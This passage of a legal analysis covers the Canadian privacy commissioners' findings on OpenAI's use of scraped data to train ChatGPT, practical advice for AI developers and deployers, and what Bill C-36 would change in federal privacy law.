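A complaint is "well-founded" if the regulator finds a breach, and "conditionally resolved" if the organization has committed to measures the regulator considers sufficient.

| Regulator | Overall result | Consent for scraped data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPC | Well-founded and conditionally resolved | OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models if it significantly reduces the risk to privacy |
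| British Columbia | Well-founded and unresolved | OpenAI has not obtained consent and cannot obtain it |
| Alberta | Well-founded and unresolved | OpenAI has not obtained consent and cannot obtain it |
| CAI | Purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved; consent and retention unresolved | OpenAI did not show that it had checked whether people were informed or had consented |

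The OPC relied heavily on the new filter. OpenAI told the commissioners that the filter masks the identifiers of private individuals but leaves information about public figures that may interest the public. The filter caught 98–99% of the personal information in a benchmark of synthetic text, according to the joint report. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, after tuning the filter on part of the benchmark. Real web pages are probably messier, and even a 1% miss rate would leave a lot of personal information in trillions of words. The filter also only limits what a model learns, because OpenAI still collects and keeps the unfiltered data.

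The OPC also thought expectations had changed, because many more people now use chatbots and are more likely to know roughly how companies train them. This argument works for someone who posts today but is less persuasive for older posts, because the commissioners had partly judged expectations by what people could have foreseen when they posted. The OPC acknowledged that future datasets would probably include old posts and information from third parties, but accepted that these might make up only a small share of the data.

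British Columbia and Alberta could not follow the OPC because their statutes define consent more precisely. British Columbia recognizes "implicit consent" when the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and the individual voluntarily provides the information to the organization for that purpose. Alberta has a similar rule on "deemed consent". Both also allow an organization to obtain consent by giving people notice and a reasonable chance to decline. OpenAI met none of these conditions, and better safeguards or changing attitudes to AI cannot replace them.

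Both regulators declined to decide whether later models comply. For now, they have joined the other regulators in making recommendations and monitoring OpenAI's commitments. But it is hard to see how any model trained on scraped pages could meet a rule that people must have given OpenAI the information about them.

In Quebec, OpenAI tried to rely on an exception for journalistic, historical or genealogical material. The CAI accepted that the exception might cover some licensed news, but not everything on the web. It also rejected the idea that ChatGPT's answers were journalism, since predicting likely words involves no editorial judgment. It thought a website's terms might sometimes inform users clearly enough for them to consent to AI training. OpenAI would have to check the context in which people had published the information and, if in doubt, not use it.

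In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, published on the day of the findings, Teresa Scassa (2026) argues that the OPC is trying to use implied consent as a substitute for "legitimate interests", which PIPEDA lacks. Scassa writes that implied consent can be a convenient fiction, but here it "moves closer to fantasy". Scassa blames the law more than the regulator, and sees value in a negotiated result that secures changes and probably avoids litigation.

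This criticism seems right. The OPC's reasons are mostly that the risk is low enough and the use valuable enough. Those are good reasons for allowing something without consent, but they do not show that anyone consented. The federal commissioner drew a similar lesson, saying in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (Dufresne, 2026) that the case reinforced the need to modernize the law.

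### What OpenAI changed and promised

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with the laws in most respects. It negotiated with the regulators anyway. Besides the filter, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists several measures that OpenAI had already taken:

- It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025.
- It added a web search feature that cites sources, so users can check some answers.
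- It began publishing tests of how accurately its models answer questions about people.
- It adopted formal retention policies.
- It found a way to block particular details about a public figure without blocking everything about them.

It also made commitments with deadlines:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| May 6, 2026 | Publish and promote a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices |
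| August 6, 2026 | Explain its sources of training data more fully; warn people without an account, before their first prompt, that it may use chats for training |
| November 6, 2026 | Make data exports easier to read and explain how to challenge them; report on the controls over retired datasets; test a safeguard that refuses requests for the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives |

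All three dates have passed, but it is unclear whether OpenAI met the August and November deadlines. It agreed to send the regulators quarterly reports with evidence until it had met every commitment, but did not promise to publish the reports.

The commitments are weaker than the commissioners' first recommendations. The commissioners had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, including social media and forums. They had also asked it to "untrain" its models on information it had collected without consent, or show why it could not. OpenAI did not commit to ending that collection, and said that removing information from a trained model was not currently feasible. The OPC decided that the measures satisfied the intent of its recommendations.

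### How the outcome compares with Gratton's position

Gratton's panel notes predate the findings, but OpenAI made a similar case for implied consent, so the findings are a fairly direct test of her argument.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the commissioners rejected most of the argument. They agreed with Gratton that people expect less privacy in what they make public, but did not agree that this lower expectation extended to AI training. They accepted that OpenAI was not specifically looking for personal information, but refused to call the collection "incidental" because OpenAI had collected so much of it. They also found that the difficulty of asking everyone for consent did not excuse OpenAI. They cited a Federal Court of Appeal decision against Facebook, under which a company cannot limit its duties by choosing a business model that makes compliance impossible. Facebook has appealed to the Supreme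 Court of Canada, which heard the case in March 2026.

The finding of overcollection is easier to reconcile with Gratton's views. She wants developers to avoid sources with a lot of sensitive information and to mask direct identifiers before training. OpenAI's early safeguards were inadequate by that standard, because it did not exclude social media or mask direct identifiers in the scraped pages when it trained these models.

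Gratton's older views on consent are also closer to the commissioners' than her panel notes suggest. In 2017 she told MPs that companies should need express consent for practices people would not expect, and the commissioners applied much the same test. She and the commissioners therefore disagree largely about what people expected in 2022, and the commissioners have the better argument.

The OPC's approach to future models looks a lot like Gratton's. The OPC reads PIPEDA flexibly, gives OpenAI credit for technical safeguards, and accepts that expectations change as people get used to a technology. The main difference is that the OPC attached conditions. It expects OpenAI to keep improving its safeguards and to be more open about its training data, while the commissioners monitor whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

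Gratton prefers reinterpreting the law to amending it, but the provincial results show a limit to that approach. PIPEDA does not define implied consent in detail, so the OPC could interpret it broadly. The British Columbia and Alberta commissioners told OpenAI that they had also read their laws pragmatically, but the wording gave them less flexibility. A developer that wants to train on scraped data from those provinces may need the legislatures to change the rules.

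The findings also give some support to her complaint about guidance. When the commissioners assessed OpenAI's openness, they used their December 2023 principles on documenting datasets to explain what the statutes required, although OpenAI had released both models before then.

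## What should organizations do now, and what would Bill C-36 change?

Gratton's panel notes contain practical advice for organizations that develop language models and for the many that now use them. Canadian privacy law makes each organization responsible for personal information "under its control", and Gratton thinks this responsibility should depend on who actually has the authority to make decisions. The developer decides what goes into a model and how to test it, while the organization deploying it decides what to use it for.

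A deployer often needs information that only the developer has. A retailer that buys a chatbot can't inspect the training data or repeat the developer's tests. It has to get that information through its contract, and a small customer may lack the bargaining power to insist on this.

### Advice for developers

Gratton's advice to developers covers four stages:

1. Choosing sources. Besides excluding high-risk sources, developers should honour opt-outs and filter out sensitive information before it reaches the training pipeline.
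2. Preparing the data. Besides masking identifiers and removing duplicates, Gratton lists "tokenization", which in data security means replacing an identifier with a stand-in code. AI engineers use the same word for splitting text into small pieces, which protects nobody's privacy.
3. Testing the trained model. They should check whether it has memorized passages from its training data and whether it leaks personal information. They should also tune it to refuse prompts that seek private information, and avoid linking chats to identifiable accounts unnecessarily.
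4. Releasing the product. They should publish clear usage policies, warn users about the product's limitations, let them opt out of training, and make it easy to submit privacy requests.

A developer that had done all this in 2022 would probably have avoided much of the overcollection finding against OpenAI, but would still have lacked valid consent in British Columbia and Alberta. Gratton also doesn't say how much leakage is acceptable. Developers should at least keep records of how they ran their tests so that they can substantiate their figures if a regulator asks, which OpenAI did not do.

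### Advice for deployers

Gratton says less about deployers, but she holds them accountable for their specific purposes, their relationships with users, and the controls on how they operate the system. The first step is to define the purpose narrowly enough to test. If the purpose is "summarizing customer complaints," a company can work out what information the tool needs, whereas "improving efficiency" could justify almost anything.

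The next step is a staff policy on which tools employees may use and what they may enter. An employer can base it on Gratton's recommendation to tell users not to enter sensitive personal information into products that aren't designed for it. In their stricter 2023 principles, the commissioners ask deployers to keep personal information out of prompts wherever they can.

Gratton wants contracts for cross-border AI arrangements to include promises of legal compliance, a clear allocation of roles, and enforceable technical and organizational measures. These terms should match "the actual processing chain", which may include a software vendor, a model developer and a cloud host. A vendor's promise not to train on customer data offers little protection if the vendor's contract with the model developer allows such training.

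Gratton recommends layered notices, with a short, plain explanation at the point where the organization collects people's information and more detail in a help centre or FAQ. The notice should come before the first prompt, but OpenAI's did not for people without an account. The interface should also keep reminding users that answers may be wrong and do not replace professional advice. Gratton doesn't think transparency requires "a full technical teardown of a model".

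### Privacy impact assessments

Quebec's Private Sector Act requires a PIA for any project to acquire or develop an information system that handles personal information, and before an organization sends such information outside the province. PIPEDA does not expressly require one.

Gratton considers PIAs useful but rarely sufficient for complex AI systems. A good one, in her view, goes beyond describing the dataset and the legal purpose. It also covers:

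- the types of personal information in the training data
- the steps taken to minimize and de-identify it
- the risk that somebody could re-identify people
- how individuals can exercise their rights

She calls the PIA a "living artifact" that needs continuous monitoring and periodic reassessment. For example, a deployer might have to revise it when a vendor switches to a new model or when staff start using a drafting tool to screen job applicants.

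The OPC's June 2026 findings on the social network X and xAI's chatbot Grok show what can happen when a company launches a product without an assessment. The OPC had widened an existing investigation of X in January 2026 after reports that people were using Grok to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. A PIA should cover how people might misuse a feature, and this misuse was easy to foresee in a tool that alters photographs on request. Assessing misuse before launch matters because a company that blocks such requests later still can't recall images already circulating.

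### Global products and local rules

AI companies usually build one product for many countries, and Gratton doesn't want them to design it "one-country-at-a-time". In every country, she would have them filter and secure the data, test for leakage and refuse requests for private information. They would then adapt their notices, languages and procedures for handling privacy requests to each place, including French for Quebec, and follow any hard local limits on collecting data or using it in new ways.

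Companies can adapt settings to one province fairly easily. OpenAI could follow the CAI's recommendation to turn off training on chats by default in Quebec without changing the product elsewhere. Limits on collection are much harder to localize, because a developer normally trains a model once and then offers it everywhere. If British Columbia's law does not allow the company to scrape a resident's old forum posts, a local privacy notice won't make the scraping lawful.

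### Lawyers who use AI

Gratton sees uses for AI in legal research, drafting, due diligence and discovery, mostly to reduce mechanical work and leave more time for analysis and advice. She warns that the output can sound certain when it is wrong, leave out important qualifiers, and include made-up citations or facts. Lawyers therefore have to verify it, and she thinks knowing where a tool fails is becoming part of basic professional competence.

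Before entering client information, a lawyer should find out whether the provider keeps prompts and uploads, whether it uses them to improve its models, who can see them, and where they are processed. Gratton also expects lawyers to document how they reviewed the work and to tell clients how they use AI. She writes that the tool can assist but can't be the "author" in any professional sense.

### What is Bill C-36?

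Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36 on June 15, 2026. According to the law-firm bulletin *Bill C-36* (Fasken, 2026), the bill is the third attempt in six years to reform the federal private-sector privacy law. It would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Unlike Bill C-27, it does not include a separate AI statute.

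The bill is at an early stage, and Parliament could amend any of the provisions below. Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed no debate beyond the bill's introduction by late July, and the bill was still at second reading in the House of Commons in late August.

Gratton is one of 18 contributors to Osler's guide to the bill, *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026). The guide's interpretations are the team's and not necessarily her own.

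The bill would make express consent the default. An organization could rely on implied consent only where appropriate, given people's reasonable expectations and the sensitivity of the information. The definition of personal information would expressly include information that an organization infers about someone, which the commissioners already treat as personal.

The bill also lists factors for judging whether a purpose is appropriate. One, in section 12(2), is how the benefits compare with the loss of privacy, after accounting for any protective measures, "technical or otherwise", that the organization has taken. Regulators would therefore have to consider technical safeguards, which is part of what Gratton wants. But she also wants regulators to treat strong safeguards as meeting legal obligations, and the bill would make them only one factor.

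### Would the new exceptions cover scraped data?

Two of the bill's exceptions to consent matter most for AI. The first, in section 18(3), is for legitimate interests. An organization could collect, use or disclose personal information without consent for an activity in which it has a legitimate interest that outweighs "any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect" on the individual. There are two further conditions:

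- A reasonable person would expect the collection, use or disclosure for that activity.
- The organization is not doing it to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions.

The organization would also have to describe its interest, carry out a PIA, take reasonable measures to reduce the harm, and keep a record for the regulator. Its public privacy information would have to describe any processing that relies on the exception.

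CIPPIC, a public interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, calls this one of the bill's most important changes. It sees value in no longer "pretending that every modern data practice rests on meaningful consent". Teresa Scassa makes a similar criticism of how the OPC used implied consent in the ChatGPT case.

Fasken cites training on publicly accessible information as an example of where consent has limits that the broader exceptions address. A developer would no longer have to argue that millions of people had consented. The conditions also do not exclude sensitive information, whose presence was one of the two reasons OpenAI's claim of implied consent failed. Sensitivity would still matter when the developer weighs its interest against the harm, and when a regulator decides whether the purpose is appropriate.

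The other reason was that people did not expect the training, and that would still be a problem. The OPC thinks expectations have changed since 2022, so the exception might well cover a recent public post that someone wrote about themselves. It is less likely to cover a post from 2009, or one that a former partner wrote about them. The developer would also have to consider harm to people as different as a politician quoted in the news and a patient named on a support forum.

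The second exception, in section 21, is for internal research, analysis and development. Osler's team thinks it is broad enough to include AI and machine learning. But it permits only the use of information, so it would not authorize scraping. The organization must also de-identify the information before using it. The exception could help a bank train a fraud model on customer records it already holds lawfully.

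Developers could find it difficult to meet the de-identification requirement even for information they already have. The bill defines de-identified information as information from which nobody can directly identify an individual, although some risk of identification remains. OpenAI's filter deliberately leaves in some details about public figures, so its output would probably not qualify. It is also unclear whether developing a chatbot for the public counts as an "internal" purpose.

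Neither exception would change the laws of British Columbia, Alberta or Quebec, so a developer that complied with the new federal law could still violate them.

### Example: a lender that flags loan applications

Suppose a finance company that is not a bank lends to people in Ontario and Quebec. It buys an AI tool that scores each loan application and flags the risky ones. An employee reviews every flagged application and decides whether to approve it.

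PIPEDA applies to the Ontario applicants today. Financial information is generally sensitive, so the lender needs express consent, and applicants must be able to understand how it will use their information. The lender must also limit what it collects, keep the information accurate and secure, and let applicants see it. This information probably includes the score and the flag, since the commissioners treat inferences as personal information. But PIPEDA has no specific rule on automated decisions and doesn't give applicants a specific right to an explanation of one.

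Section 12.1 of Quebec's Private Sector Act does contain such a rule, but it covers only decisions based exclusively on automated processing. It does not cover the employee's decision about a flagged application if the employee really considers the case. If employees accept whatever the tool recommends, the lender would have a harder time showing that a human made the decision.

The lender should also check what happens to applications the tool does not flag. If the system approves them without human involvement, those approvals are exclusively automated decisions, so the Quebec rule applies even though the applicants got what they wanted.

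Bill C-36 would cover much more. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision makers". Osler's team writes that the word "assist" could cover an algorithm that flags applications for human review, as this tool does. The main duties would apply to predictions, recommendations and decisions that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, which would very likely include a recommendation about a loan.

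| | PIPEDA today | Quebec's Private Sector Act | Bill C-36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does an automated-decision rule cover the flag? | No such rule | No, if an employee really decides | Very likely, because the tool assists the employee |
| Notice | General duty to be open about privacy practices | Tell the person by the time they learn of the decision | Publish a general account of how the organization uses such systems |
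| Explanation on request | Access to personal information, but no specific right to reasons | The information used, and the reasons and main factors | The type and source of the information, and the reasons or main factors |
| Human review | No specific right | A chance to make observations to an employee who can review the decision | A chance to make written representations to an employee who can review the result |

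Quebec's Act would presumably still govern the Quebec applicants. Ontario applicants could then demand an explanation of a flag, but Quebec applicants could not. The lender's simplest solution would be to offer everyone the same explanation. It should also make sure its vendor can supply the main factors behind each score, because "the software flagged it" will not meet the legal requirement or satisfy the applicant.

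Osler's team notes that the bill gives people no express right to object to automated decisions, unlike the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

### Penalties and contracts

PIPEDA has no administrative penalties. The bill would let the regulator impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is higher. Breaches subject to a penalty would include collecting more information than necessary, failing to obtain valid consent, and having an inappropriate purpose. For certain knowing breaches, a court could impose a fine of up to $25 million or 5% of revenue. People could also sue for damages after a final finding of a breach.

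The bill does not adopt the limits on penalties that Gratton proposed to MPs in 2017. "Appropriate purpose" is an open-ended standard, and the regulator could penalize the company without warning it first. However, the regulator would have to consider whether the company had exercised due diligence, and could not penalize it if it was complying with an approved certification program at the time.

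The lender could face a penalty if it never published a general account of its automated decision tool. But Osler's list of penalties leaves out the sections that require an organization to explain an individual result and let the person contest it. The regulator could still order the lender to comply, and knowingly disobeying an order may be an offence.

The bill would also affect AI contracts. A service provider that uses a client's information for its own purposes would become fully responsible for it under the Act. This could include AI vendors that train on their clients' prompts. Organizations would also have to complete a PIA before sending personal information outside Canada, which would affect the many Canadian businesses that use American AI services.

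### A new regulator

A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada would take over the OPC's role in the private sector. The OPC would still oversee federal government bodies, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's New Privacy Regulator*. The federal cabinet would appoint the new commission's three to five members. The commission would also administer Bill C-34, a proposed online safety law covering social media and chatbots.

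One member, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate complaints and issue notices containing penalties and proposed orders. Other members of the commission would hear any challenge, and either side could then appeal to the Federal Court. These powers are much stronger than the OPC's power to recommend. But the commission would have so few members that those reviewing a notice would be close colleagues of the commissioner who issued it.

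As an Agent of Parliament, the privacy commissioner answers to the legislature rather than the government, but the new commission would report through a minister. In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, calls this "a serious downgrade in independence". He knows of no democratic peer that gives responsibility for private-sector privacy to a body that also polices online harms.

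Scassa also points out in National Magazine's *Is the feds' digital privacy bill enlightened or uncertain* that the bill does not require the commission's members to have any privacy experience. Another interviewee is less worried, because the broadcasting regulator and the Competition Bureau work effectively without being agents of Parliament. That is somewhat reassuring about the commission's competence, but less so about its independence, since the minister who introduced the bill is also responsible for AI.

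The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objects to the rules themselves. In its *Proposed Bill C-36 Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, privacy director Tamir Israel says the bill offers "scant constraints on AI" and lets businesses keep "superficially de-identified" data indefinitely. The second point is partly right, because organizations could refuse requests to access, correct or delete de-identified information. But Osler's team does not list the general limit on retention among the duties the bill would lift for such information, so businesses may not be able to keep it indefinitely.

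The first point depends on what people expect a privacy law to do. The bill would give people explanations of significant automated decisions, and officials have said its right to deletion could help people get deepfakes taken down. However, the bill has no general rules for testing dangerous models, and no companion AI act supplies them.

The government defends the single regulator by arguing that privacy and technology regulation overlap. According to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*, officials gave the example of children's data, which involves both privacy rights and the design of online platforms. More broadly, the government argues that the bill balances individual privacy against organizations' legitimate needs. In *Bill C-36* (2026), Department of Justice Canada cites this balance to argue that the restrictions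 on personal information are compatible with freedom of expression, a right Clearview AI invoked with partial success in Alberta.

Officials said the new commission could take up to 18 months to set up after the bill becomes law (BetaKit, *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*). PIPEDA and the privacy commissioner's current role would continue during the transition. Geist (2026) expects the delay to push the reform's practical effect to "2030 or later".
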